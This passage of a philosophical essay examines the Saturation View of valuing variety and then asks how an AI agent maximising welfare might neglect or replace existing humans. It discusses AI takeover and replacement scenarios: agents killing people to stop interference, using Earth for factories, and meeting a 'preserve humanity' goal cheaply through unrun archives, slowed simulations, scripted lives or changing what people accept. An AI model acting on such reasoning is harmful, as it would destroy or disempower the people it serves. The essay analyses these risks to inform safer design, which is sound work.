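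MacAskill met the same difficulty when he considered basing his theory on the claim that two identical experiences are really one. Scott Alexander's story *Answer to Job*, in which God explains why he did not create endless copies of a perfect world, relies on this idea. On this view, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy with one object in a different shade adds as much as the original. In his replies to readers of the Forethought draft, MacAskill says he gave up this approach because the best future under it would be a huge number of almost identical lives with unimportant details varied.

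### The Saturation View

MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney developed the Saturation View to avoid this. The Forethought draft compares all possible experiences to a colour wheel with an array of tiny lights above it. Each actual experience sends current to the light above its colour and, more weakly, to the lights nearby. The more current a light already receives, the less brightness extra current adds, and no light can exceed a certain brightness. A good world lights up as much of the wheel as possible.

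The full theory has these parts:

- Types. A type is the qualitative character of an experience, such as whether it is joy or awe, what it is about, and how it changes while it lasts. How good the experience is, its welfare level, is not part of its type.
- Distance. Similar types lie close together in a landscape of types, and each region of the landscape has a size.
- Intensity. Each experience adds an amount proportional to its welfare at its own point, and less at points further away, up to a limited reach.
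- Illumination. A concave function $\varphi$ turns intensity into illumination, starting from 0 and approaching 1 without reaching it.

To value a world, one adds up illumination over the whole landscape, separately for good and bad experiences, and subtracts:

$$V = \int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^+(s)\big)\,d\mu(s) - \int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^-(s)\big)\,d\mu(s).$$

Here $s$ is a point in the landscape, $I^+$ and $I^-$ are the intensities of positive and negative welfare, $d\mu$ measures the size of regions, and $C(s)$ is the most value available at $s$. The total of $C$ over the landscape is finite, which limits how good or bad a world can be.

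The draft includes a toy version with nine types arranged in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are high-welfare types, and the middle cell is a low-welfare type. A high-welfare experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones, so an experience in an edge cell illuminates six cells and one in a corner cell illuminates four. A low-welfare experience illuminates only the middle cell. If a cell receives intensity $x$, its illumination is $x/(x+1)$.

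Suppose an agent can create 99 units of welfare. If it puts them all into one edge type, six cells receive 16.5 units each. Each of those cells has an illumination of 16.5/17.5, or about 0.943, so the world is worth about 5.66. If the agent spreads the units equally over the eight high-welfare types, each corner cell receives about 7.2 units, each edge cell 12.4 and the middle cell 20.6. Their illuminations are about 0.878, 0.925 and 0.954 respectively, and the total over all nine cells is about 8.17.

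| How the agent uses 99 units of welfare | Cells lit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All in one corner type | 4 | 3.84 |
| All in one edge type | 6 | 5.66 |
| Equally over all eight high-welfare types | 9 | 8.17 |
| Equally over the four edge types only | 9 | 8.21 |

A monoculture could never be worth more than 6, however much welfare it contained, while a varied world can approach 9. With only one unit of welfare, the edge monoculture scores 0.86 and the equal spread 0.89, so variety makes little difference until there is a lot of welfare. Unlike the diversity indices, the Saturation View gives an agent a reason to create more good lives as well as more varied ones.

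The last row of the table is less reassuring, because the best way to spread the welfare leaves out the four corner types. Edge types light the corners as well as themselves. The diversity index that corrects for similarity had a comparable defect, since it left out human minds when they lay between other kinds. MacAskill intends each type in the full theory to light only a tiny neighbourhood, so anything the agent left out would closely resemble something it had made. That would be harmless if the measure of distance were right. But if the measure placed human experiences close enough to those of some other mind, the agent could light the human region without making any humans.

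### Whether variety is good for its own sake

The Saturation View treats variety as valuable for its own sake. MacAskill accepts that variety also helps people to explore and learn, and that it is a sensible hedge for anyone unsure what is valuable. These benefits could explain away the intuition behind the view, but he still thinks that Homogeneity, the world of copies, would be worse than Variety.

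MacAskill asks readers to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has experienced so far. Another moment is very slightly better for the same resources, so the future consists of endless repetitions of that one, and nobody ever experiences the first. This seems to him a tremendous loss. A commenter on *The saturation view some responses*, where readers discussed his replies, suspects that the sense of loss comes from the usual benefits of novelty. Given a choice between an amazing experience and a slightly lesser one, with no memory of having had either, the commenter would choose the amazing one. But people without the memory can't tell whether they are repeating an experience, and MacAskill is asking readers to judge repetition.

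MacAskill also argues that most people would want variety within their own lives. He extends this to whole populations using an idea from the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, that we should judge an outcome by asking what we would want if we had to live through every life in it. Someone who thinks a life of endless repetition would be poor should then think the same of a world of endlessly repeated lives. Another commenter on his replies objects that people judge their own lives as wholes rather than by adding up good moments, and that this may not carry over to collections of strangers. The argument seems strongest for those who already regard the boundaries between people as unimportant.

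MacAskill also says that the first *David* mattered more than any replica of it, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time mattered more than reaching it for the thousandth. A commenter on the forum version of the Forethought draft imagines a polar bear walking a route that no bear has walked before, with the same welfare as on any other route. The commenter doesn't care that the route is new. The cases may differ because sculpting the *David* and reaching the Pole were achievements. If so, MacAskill's examples show that being the first to do something difficult is valuable, but not that every new type of experience is.

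Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* gives a different reason to value variety. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that people can discover which lives are good only through "experiments in living". On this account, variety is a means of finding out what is worth wanting, and no theorist can list the results in advance. An agent might therefore stop needing variety once there was nothing left to discover. The essay implies that this wouldn't happen, since future people will have knowledge that nobody has now.

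Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps with old problems in population ethics. One is the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this because enough tiny amounts add up to any total. In the toy version, lives barely worth living light only the middle cell, so together they can never be worth more than 1.

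A paradox about adding people leads to the same conclusion in two steps that look harmless. The first step takes a population of excellent lives, makes everyone in it slightly better off, and adds a vast number of people with barely good lives. The second shares welfare out equally while raising the average a little, which leaves everyone's life barely worth living. On the Saturation View, the second step is guaranteed to be an improvement only if it leaves the types of life unchanged, and a population of barely good lives can't contain all the types that were there before.

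The ceiling on value also prevents what philosophers call fanaticism, which means giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. On the total view, a big enough prize can always make such a gamble worthwhile. In the toy version, no world can be worth more than 9, so an agent certain of a world worth 5.66 would reject any gamble that has less than about a 63% chance of success and yields nothing if it fails.

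A reader of the Forethought summary asked why value should have a ceiling, since a logarithm also has diminishing returns. A logarithm applied to each region of the landscape would also favour variety, but enough barely good lives could then outweigh a utopia. MacAskill therefore needs the ceiling to avoid fanaticism and the Repugnant Conclusion, not to favour variety. The ceiling's purpose matters because most of the serious objections to the view arise where illumination is close to its ceiling.

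### Who benefits from variety

Thornley's objection goes further than the conflict with Pareto. He says nobody gains from the added variety, and that even the person who chose Variety wouldn't care about it if they then had to live in that world. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes that we should judge a utopia by how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

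MacAskill's deepest reply is that utilitarians already deny that the boundaries between people matter in themselves, so one could treat all beings as parts of a single collective person. What happens in other lives could then affect how much value a life adds, just as what someone did last year can affect the value of doing it again. He also keeps the Pareto principle for cases where everyone goes on living the same type of life, so the world improves if some of them become better off.

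Another reader thinks this misses why welfare matters, which is that it is good for the person who has it. The reader objects that, on the Saturation View, giving one person a single M&M could be better than giving perfect bliss to any number of people, if nobody had ever tasted anything like it and many others had already had the bliss. The arithmetic of the toy version supports this claim. If a cell already has a million units of intensity, a second million adds about 0.0000005 to the value of the world. A thousandth of a unit in a dark cell adds about 0.001, or 2,000 times as much.

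MacAskill's answer to such cases is what he calls soft saturation, a curve that stays almost straight for a long time. With

$$\varphi(x) = \frac{x}{(1+x^k)^{1/k}}$$

and $k = 10$, illumination is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to the ceiling. If reaching that point took trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies, no choice that people face today would involve trading bliss for an M&M. An agent with a galaxy might still face one, however, and agents of that kind are the ones the view is supposed to guide.

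The same mechanism can favour unusual people over ordinary ones. If the theory counts whole lives, it could recommend helping an eccentric over someone who is worse off and would gain more, because the second person's life resembles many others. MacAskill prefers to count experiences mainly for this reason. A reader with an identical twin asked whether he was worth less than other people. If the value of extra copies declines gradually, one near-copy would make no noticeable difference.

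### Lives of mixed joy and pain

Several readers argued that the Repugnant Conclusion returns in another form. A life can be barely worth living because it is dull, but also because great joys and terrible pains almost cancel out. Lives of the second sort can be arbitrarily varied, so a huge number of them could still add up to great value even if repeated copies count for less.

Counting experiences instead of lives doesn't prevent this. A population could have every kind of joy and only one kind of pain, repeated in every life. Each kind of joy would add value, while the pain, being only one kind, would soon reach its own ceiling and subtract almost nothing more. MacAskill accepts that his view would rank such a population above many worlds of excellent lives. He doesn't find this repugnant, and is commissioning research into whether most people do. He suggests that one could instead deny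 that these lives have the sort of variety worth having.

A commenter on the forum overview of the Forethought draft adds that mixed experiences could be made more and more complex, so that no two were alike and their value added up without limit. That can't happen if the landscape's total value is finite. But MacAskill built this finite total into the theory as an assumption, along with the rule that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the landscape.

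Paolo Lammens, commenting on the forum version, calls this last rule an arbitrary patch because barely good lives might be more diverse than excellent ones. MacAskill gives some independent reasons for the rule, arguing that the range of barely good welfare levels is tiny compared with the range above it, and that some experiences, such as creative insight, may not exist in a barely good form. These reasons are plausible for single experiences but much weaker for whole lives.

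### Distant and infinite populations

A theory is separable if people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. Total utilitarianism is separable, but the Saturation View isn't, because it makes the value of adding a life depend on how many similar lives exist elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) note that separability matters for perhaps the most important practical question in population ethics, which is how to weigh the long-term survival of civilisation against the welfare of people alive now.

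Tobias Häberli, another commenter on the forum version, considers this the strongest objection. If enough similar lives exist in distant galaxies, a new life full of depth and happiness adds almost nothing, and we can probably never know whether they do. MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has to give up separability, because a world is varied only if the things in it differ. He also thinks his view departs from separability only mildly. If each experience reaches a tiny part of the landscape, aliens or ancient Egyptians would affect our choices only if there had been vast numbers of them with experiences very like ours. If a perfect replica of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it seems reasonable to him to create something new instead.

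Häberli answers that huge numbers also make the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, so defenders of a theory designed to avoid it can't dismiss the theory's own problems with huge numbers as unrealistic. This seems fair.

Distant populations could also make the objective almost linear again, as they do for average utilitarianism, and so bring back monocultures. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of the square roots of the welfare in kinds A and B, and a million units of each already exist elsewhere. The agent would put about its first 20,300 units into A before making any of B. The same could happen on the Saturation View if distant populations had already lit the landscape evenly. If they had left large parts of it dark, the agent would have good reason to light those parts.

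Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same point about humanity's small share of the universe in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025). A concave function could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. But an agent might then choose one option over another that had at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of overall value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

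In an infinite universe with enough variety, every part of the landscape might already be as bright as it can be, so nothing anyone did would change the world's value. One reader concluded that even murder would then not make the world worse. MacAskill considers accepting that such a world can't be improved, but leans towards measuring brightness with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Another good life would then always make the world better, if only by an infinitely small amount.

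In practice, an agent would rarely need that refinement. Even a small probability that the landscape wasn't full would determine its choice, because its options would be almost equally good if the landscape were full. The Saturation View also handles some infinite worlds better than adding up welfare does. If an infinite monoculture gained a few lives of very different types, total welfare would still be infinite, but the world would be better on the Saturation View.

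### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view comes from worlds with a great deal of suffering. If bad experiences also have diminishing effects, more suffering barely lowers a world's value once there is enough of the same type. Suppose the toy world contains 4,000 units of suffering in one corner type, or 1,000 in each of its four cells. Another 4,000 units would lower the world's value by only about 0.002, and a mild pleasure of 0.01 units in a dark part of the grid would outweigh that loss. Häberli responds that torture is no less bad for its victim because others have suffered in the same way.

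The obvious remedy, letting suffering add up without limit while keeping the ceiling on good experiences, brings back fanaticism. An agent would then accept a billion galaxies of suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a vast number of lives only slightly worse than nothing, even if a far larger utopia came with that chance. MacAskill also considers a limit on badness that is much further from zero than the limit on goodness. Additional suffering would then count for little only in worlds that already contain astronomical amounts of it.

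He argues that the problem affects any theory that limits how bad a world can be, not only his own. An agent following such a theory may not know whether the universe is empty or already full of suffering. It could choose a plan that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If the full universe would contain enough suffering already, maximising expected value recommends the plan. One must therefore accept fanaticism, give up maximising expected value, or accept that added suffering can count for very little. Although other theories share this problem, the result is no more acceptable in an agent with real power, which would have little reason to relieve suffering in the worlds that had the most of it.

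It is also unclear whether variety should make suffering worse. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one that repeats its worst torture, but the commenter who imagined the polar bear just wants less suffering. One version of the Saturation View treats all suffering as a single type, so variety doesn't affect how bad it is. Another reader worried that the view makes factory farming seem less bad than people think, because animals may have less varied experiences than humans. With a curve as soft as the one MacAskill has in mind, there are far too few farm animals today for this to matter.

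### Whether the function is simple

The formula for the Saturation View fits on one line, but to maximise it, an agent would also need to know the welfare of every possible experience, how far apart any two types of experience are, how large each region of the landscape is, how much value each region can hold, and how far each experience reaches.

For now, MacAskill treats these "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", and doesn't claim that they are measurable facts. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The Cosmos essay objects that a map drawn to fit its author's intuitions will produce whatever results the author wants. That is a reasonable complaint against anyone who presents the results as discoveries, but moral philosophers often adjust a theory until it fits their considered judgements. A designer who has to give the map to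 an AI has a more practical problem, because the AI will apply it to cases where nobody has judgements for it to fit.

One reader showed that the outcome depends heavily on how finely the map divides experiences. The reader compared a life that includes friendship, love, sport, scholarship and art, all at their best, with the life of an artist who lives like a monk and makes only one kind of painting. If the map is coarse, the first life already covers most of what matters, and a universe of copies of it would lose little. If the map is very fine, the artist's life adds something new, but so does every other lopsided life, and the agent ends up collecting permutations of such lives.

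The formula can't settle how much each difference between experiences should count, and mistakes in either direction could be serious. If the map gave great weight to the shade of a background object, the agent could fill the landscape with one blissful experience in front of a million backgrounds, and score as well as if it had created a million civilisations. If the map gave no weight to the difference between having friends and only believing one has them, the agent would have no reason to create real friendships. The diversity indices also needed a table of similarities, and the Saturation View adds a measure of welfare and a limit for each region.

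A designer might try to keep the map short with a rule, such as asking people how different two experiences feel. That would work for tea and coffee, but not for experiences that no human brain can have, which may make up most of the landscape. The Saturation View's formula is short, but the full function is probably long once the map is included. The view corrects the arithmetic that made a linear total favour copies, but the designer still has to specify which differences matter.

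### A narrower target

MacAskill thinks that the Saturation View makes a good future harder to reach, although a ceiling on value might seem to make it easier. In his replies, he imagines a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives, all human or descended from humans. Without AI minds or alien forms of life, that future could still miss most of the value available, because human lives may occupy only a small part of the landscape.

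The size of the loss depends on how much of the landscape each type of experience can light. In the toy version, one edge type can light two-thirds of the grid. But MacAskill suggests that the best futures would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If each type could light only one part in $10^{24}$ of the landscape's value, a civilisation with a billion widely different types would achieve at most one part in $10^{15}$. Value would then be more fragile than Grace suggested, since an AI could learn to produce excellent human lives and still achieve almost none of the possible value.

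Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion without assuming the Saturation View. They set extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. They suggest that value may work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a world of happy and free clones could fall far short. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, each factor averages 0.5 but their product averages only about 0.03.

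They also argue that a ceiling makes a theory very demanding about harm if good and bad things add up separately, as they do on the Saturation View. Suppose a utopia around one star reaches half the maximum value, and bad things count as heavily as good ones. A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies could then lose half its value if it contained a single star system's worth of bad things. On the Saturation View, those bad things would also have to be varied enough to fill much of the negative landscape.

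People may still hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. In that essay, MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve 5% to 10% of its potential value, up from his previous estimate of below 1%.

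Variety may be especially hard to reach without coordination, because individuals have little reason to supply it. If everyone in the future looks for the best life for themselves, they may all find the same one. Each person's choice would be sensible, but the world would be much less varied than any of them wanted. People who valued variety might then agree to live in different ways, much as people who value clean air agree to limits on pollution.

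## Preserving existing human minds, not only kinds of mind

The Saturation View and the diversity indices give no weight to any particular person, so a future could score well on them without including anyone who is alive today. An agent following them might have little reason to keep human minds, because other minds produce value with fewer resources. It might also keep humanity as a kind of mind but replace the individuals.

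### When human minds are inefficient

Kinds A and B differed in efficiency by only 1%, so even a slightly concave function gave B nearly half the resources. Suppose instead that human minds produce a thousandth as much welfare per unit of resources as the best kind of mind. If an agent divides its resources between these two kinds, the human share depends heavily on which concave function it applies to each kind's welfare, $x$:

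| Function | Human share of resources |
|---|---|
| $\ln x$ | 50% |
| $x^{0.5}$ | About 0.1% |
| $x^{0.9}$ | About one part in $10^{27}$ |
| $x/(x+1)$ | Nothing until the best kind has about 31 units, then rising towards 97% |

A 0.1% share of 100 billion Earth-sized planets would give humans 100 million planets. A share of one part in $10^{27}$ would give them about 600,000 tonnes of matter, enough for ten million human bodies with none left over for a place to live.

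The logarithm protects humans because it falls without limit as a kind's welfare approaches zero, so no gain elsewhere can make up for losing a kind. But it protects every other kind on the list equally, so with a million kinds, humans would get a millionth of the resources. A small change to the function, such as using $\ln(1+x)$, also removes the protection, and humans then get nothing until the best kind has 999 units.

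With the bounded function $x/(x+1)$, which the toy version of the Saturation View also uses, giving the best kind slightly more resources adds value at the rate $1/(1+x)^2$ once it has $x$ units. The first resources given to humans add value at a rate of 0.001, so the two rates are equal when $1+x$ is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. Beyond that point, the agent gives humans about 32 units of resources for every further unit it gives the best kind, because the best kind is already close to its ceiling and humans need far more resources to approach theirs.

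The agent is this generous to humans only because there are just two kinds of mind. If a thousand other kinds were as efficient as the best one, humans would get nothing until the agent had given the others more than 30,000 units. An agent that could keep inventing efficient kinds might never give humans anything.

### Digital minds as rivals

The gap may be more than a thousandfold. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare out of resources than humans do. They call a mind that is superhumanly good at this a super-beneficiary.

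Some of the nine concern the time and resources needed to create and run minds. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Software can also be copied quickly, whereas humans take nine months to produce a baby and many more years to raise it to adulthood. Running a digital mind faster requires a roughly proportional increase in hardware, so it doesn't much reduce the resources needed for each year of experience, but it lets one individual use far more resources than any human could.

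Others concern how good the experiences are. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects those chances nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers designing a mind from scratch could make its pleasures as intense as the worst pains, and leave out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures.

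Other theories of welfare don't favour humans either. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would refuse to count such an odd desire, but digital minds could also have ordinary desires, such as those for love and knowledge, in forms that are easy to satisfy. If welfare consists in having goods such as friendship and achievement, digital minds might have deeper friendships than ours and complete far more elaborate projects.

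Size is another reason to doubt that human minds are the most efficient. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, an agent should build vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, the agent should build a few enormous ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare grew faster than resource use up to about our size and more slowly beyond it, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Even then, much of the human brain would add little welfare for the resources it uses. Large parts of it process detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

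*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate super-beneficiaries with large populations. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual who turns resources into welfare better than any human, but the first of the nine routes is that digital minds could outnumber us. The distinction matters to someone who thinks that one being with an enormous claim is different from a million beings with ordinary claims, but not to an agent maximising total welfare, which considers only the sum.

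Shulman and Bostrom say that where super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism would have us transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish" once we stopped being useful. They assume that suitably designed machines could be conscious, which nobody has established. If machines couldn't be conscious, an agent maximising happiness would have no use for digital minds, but it could still redesign living brains, so human minds would not be safe.

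### The replacement argument

Existing people would be at risk of replacement even if human minds were the best kind. Suppose there are eight billion people, each with a welfare of 80, and an agent can replace each of them with someone of exactly the same kind whose welfare is 81. Replacing everyone would raise total welfare by eight billion without changing any diversity index. If the newcomers' welfare were also 80, the agent would be indifferent between keeping people and replacing them.

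Replacing people takes resources, which gives existing people some protection. Suppose that each replacement uses as many resources as supporting a person for ten years, and that the successor produces the same welfare with 1% fewer resources. The agent would recover the resources it used after 1,000 years. An agent planning for billions of years would therefore make the replacement, although a human ruler would not bother.

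In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described the charge that a utilitarian can't object to someone painlessly killing everybody if equally happy people replace them. Knutsson (2017) discusses two versions. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with beings such as sentient machines, so that the future contains slightly more well-being. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world already contains no suffering, and the gain may again be slight. A theory on which we should maximise total well-being implies that the killing is right in both cases.

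Knutsson isn't recommending this. Philosophers often reject negative utilitarianism because it seems to favour destroying the world, and he argues that ordinary utilitarianism has an equally serious problem. He considers three replies utilitarians might give.

They might accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, has written that humans should step aside if wiser and happier beings can take over, and he imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. But as far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never endorsed killing everyone, and he may have a gradual, peaceful succession in mind. Most people would find it much easier to accept a world in which everyone lives out their life and leaves the future to other beings than one in which everyone is killed. Maximising total welfare gives this difference weight only through its effects on welfare, and waiting eighty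 years for everyone to die naturally would delay the arrival of better-off successors.

They might also say that killing everyone will never be the best option in practice. The attempt could fail and ruin a good future, and people with different values usually gain more by cooperating. Knutsson finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI would be best by utilitarian standards. But he thinks some agent might eventually be confident enough that an AI would act on the right values. Such an AI might use people as fuel, or kill them to stop them interfering with its plans. Most practical reasons for restraint depend on people being able to resist or on the agent being unsure of success, so they weaken as the agent becomes more powerful.

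Finally, utilitarians such as R. M. Hare hold that people get better results by sticking to firm rules, including a rule against killing, than by calculating the consequences of each act. Knutsson answers that killing everyone could still be the right act by the utilitarian's own standard, even if someone with the best possible habits would never do it. The best habits also vary from person to person, and a dictator might do the most good by being prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. Hare's argument is weaker still for a powerful AI. People need rules partly because they calculate badly and favour themselves, and an AI that did neither would have less reason to follow one. Its designers could build in a rule against killing anyway, but people's protection would then come from that rule rather than from maximising the total.

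Some theories that judge whole lives offer more protection. Suppose a critical-level theory subtracts 50 units from each life's welfare, and a person gains one unit a year. If she lives for 80 years, she contributes 30. If the agent kills her after 40 years and replaces her with someone equally happy who also lives for 40, each life contributes −10, so the agent would let her live. But if the successor gained three units a year, the two lives would contribute 60 in total, and the agent would kill her.

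A different defence of replacement starts from Parfit's view that psychological connections, rather than personal identity, are what matters in survival. You have what matters if someone in the future has the right connections to you, such as your memories, intentions and character. On this view, replacing a person with a perfect copy might be no worse than a night's sleep. But it wouldn't justify the replacement in Suboptimal Earth, because the new beings there need not share any of the victims' memories or plans.

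### Valuing particular things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. A person can value something as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. They can also value it because of a special relation to it, as parents value their own children. Cohen considers more briefly the idea that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything. The bias is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* makes clear, so a large enough gain could still justify a replacement.

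In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this treats the statue as a mere vessel for its beauty. The same criticism applies to an agent maximising total happiness, which cares about a person only as a place where happiness occurs.

Nebel shares the intuition but doubts that Cohen has explained it. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and value it for that reason. If you lose it but gain another of her dresses that is valuable in the same way, it isn't obvious that you have much to regret, even if you never thought of the first dress as a mere means to something else. Cohen's principle also seems too broad, since nobody needs to preserve a sandcastle for ever or keep a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

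The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a version that depends on attachment, in which we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. This explains why parents wouldn't trade in their children, but it would do little to restrain an AI that wasn't attached to anyone. Nebel objects that we have reason to preserve things we don't value ourselves, such as other people's children, and even things that nobody has ever encountered, such as distant planets.

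Nebel proposes that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, preserving it is good for it. Living longer is usually good for a person. But many philosophers hold that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to miss out. If that is right, we have no reason to create successors for their own sake, and creating them doesn't make up for what the dead have lost. By contrast, we can replace a pleasant sensation with a better one without wronging anything, because we care about the sensation for the sake of the person who has it.

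This explains why people are harder to replace than pleasures, and of the three accounts it seems the best for human minds. But it assumes that creating a happy person doesn't benefit that person, which is disputed. Someone who thinks it does could still weigh that benefit against the loss of an existing person.

A utility function could include a bias of this kind. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that a theory which ranks actions by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by giving final value to properties such as historical significance. Replacing an old statue with a replica loses something because the replica lacks the original's history. Similarly, an outcome can include a world's whole history, so a designer could add a bonus to every outcome in which the people alive today survive.

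The bonus would have to be large compared with the value the function gives to human welfare. If humans produce 0.001 units of value per unit of resources and the best minds produce 1, the bonus must add at least 0.999, which is 999 times what the human lives would otherwise be worth. A mild preference for existing things, like the one that makes someone keep a slightly worse statue, would be far too small.

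The designer must also decide whom the bonus covers. Nebel points out that a principle favouring whatever exists now would protect the replacements once they existed. He imagines All Souls College, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, turning into a Christian rock label. Cohen's principle would then give us some reason to keep the label. A list of everyone alive on a fixed date avoids this problem but leaves out anyone born later. If the agent instead lost value whenever anyone died, it could reduce its losses by preventing births, as Heitzig and Potham's robot would.

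Caring only about existing people also doesn't ensure that the agent looks after all of them. Shulman and Bostrom note that an existing person could benefit from running at a higher speed, so someone who became a digital mind might be able to use enormous resources. An agent maximising the total welfare of people now alive could then give everything to whoever converted resources into welfare best. Applying a concave function to each person's welfare, instead of to each kind of mind, would prevent this. If the agent maximised the sum of the logarithms of people's welfare, and each person's welfare were proportional to their resources, eight billion people would share 100 billion planets equally, getting 12.5 each.

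### How little it would cost

Compared with what a powerful agent might control, humanity needs very little. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, and the Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- A. Humans get all the resources.
- B. Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C. Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

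For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For an ordinary human, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because 0.01% of an astronomically rich future would make everyone far wealthier than they are today.

Suppose that, without an agreement, A and B are equally likely. Each side scores close to 100 if it gets its way and close to 0 if it doesn't, so each expects about 50. Under C one side gets 99.99 and the other gets 90 or more, so both should want to agree to C in advance. Keeping the agreement is harder, because once the super-beneficiaries are in control, an agent maximising total welfare could gain another 0.01% by breaking it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold humanity's rights. These minds would have to care about the agreement itself, not only about total welfare.

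An agent might also spare people because its utility function gave them a small weight, but only if the weight takes the right form. If the function gives human welfare a low fixed value per unit of resources, humans are just another inefficient kind of mind and receive nothing. The function needs a separate term for people's survival, worth more than the agent could get from the same resources elsewhere. If survival takes one star system out of 100 billion, the term must be worth about a hundred-billionth of everything the agent could achieve. So a bonus 999 times the value of the human lives themselves can still be tiny compared with the value the agent could get from a galaxy.

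AI systems might acquire such a weight without anyone designing it, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2023 in online exchanges with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many humans would give up a little to respect the wishes of weaker creatures that already exist. Christiano thought that an AI with a messy mixture of preferences might have a similar attitude, and that even a weight of one part in a trillion could be enough for people to survive.

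Soares replied that caring about people in the way they would want involves many details, such as which beings count, what their preferences are, and what it means to satisfy them. So kindness isn't a single quantity that an AI must have at least a little of. An AI could care slightly about something close to kindness and still produce an outcome that nobody would recognise as kind.

Yudkowsky added in a 2024 essay that a superintelligence would still give something up by leaving Earth its share of sunlight, even though the amount is small. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault doesn't give 77 dollars to everyone who points out how little he would miss it. The comparison answers the claim that an AI would spare humanity just because doing so takes few resources, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who was arguing that an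 AI might actually want to help.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free people would be the best way to satisfy almost none of the preferences an AI is likely to have. They apply this even to an AI that wanted something like pets, since humans probably wouldn't make the best ones. Similarly, people who wanted animal companions bred wolves into dogs, including breeds as unlike wolves as the Pekinese.

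The two sides largely agree about how many resources preserving humans would take, but disagree about what training would make an AI want, which calculation can't settle. Christiano's point is encouraging for a designer who could choose the goal, because a term for human survival could have very little weight and still work. Soares's point concerns the term's content, and giving the term more weight would not correct a mistake in it.

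An agent might also have to give up more to preserve people at the beginning than the share of sunlight suggests. Suppose it loses a billionth of everything it could ever reach for each year it delays expanding into space. A weight of one part in a trillion would then justify a delay of only a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. If the agent could expand much faster by using the Earth's surface for factories, a weight that small would not protect the people living there.

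### What counts as preserving someone

Even if a designer gives an agent a strong enough reason to preserve every human mind that exists today, the easiest way to comply might be to store them as data. If a complete description of a mind takes $10^{15}$ bits, eight billion minds take $10^{24}$ bytes. At the theoretical limit for storing data in DNA, about 455 exabytes per gram, they would fit into a little over two kilograms. The agent could put this archive somewhere safe and take the Earth apart, which would preserve every mind but leave nobody able to think or feel anything again.

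More demanding goals rule out the archive but have cheap solutions of their own:

| What the agent must ensure | A cheap way to do it |
|---|---|
| Every person's mind is described somewhere | An archive that nobody ever runs |
| Every person's mind keeps running | Simulations slowed down a millionfold, or one afternoon on repeat |
| Every person keeps having new experiences | Simulated lives that the agent scripts |
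| Every person's mind changes only in ways they accept | Changing what people are willing to accept |

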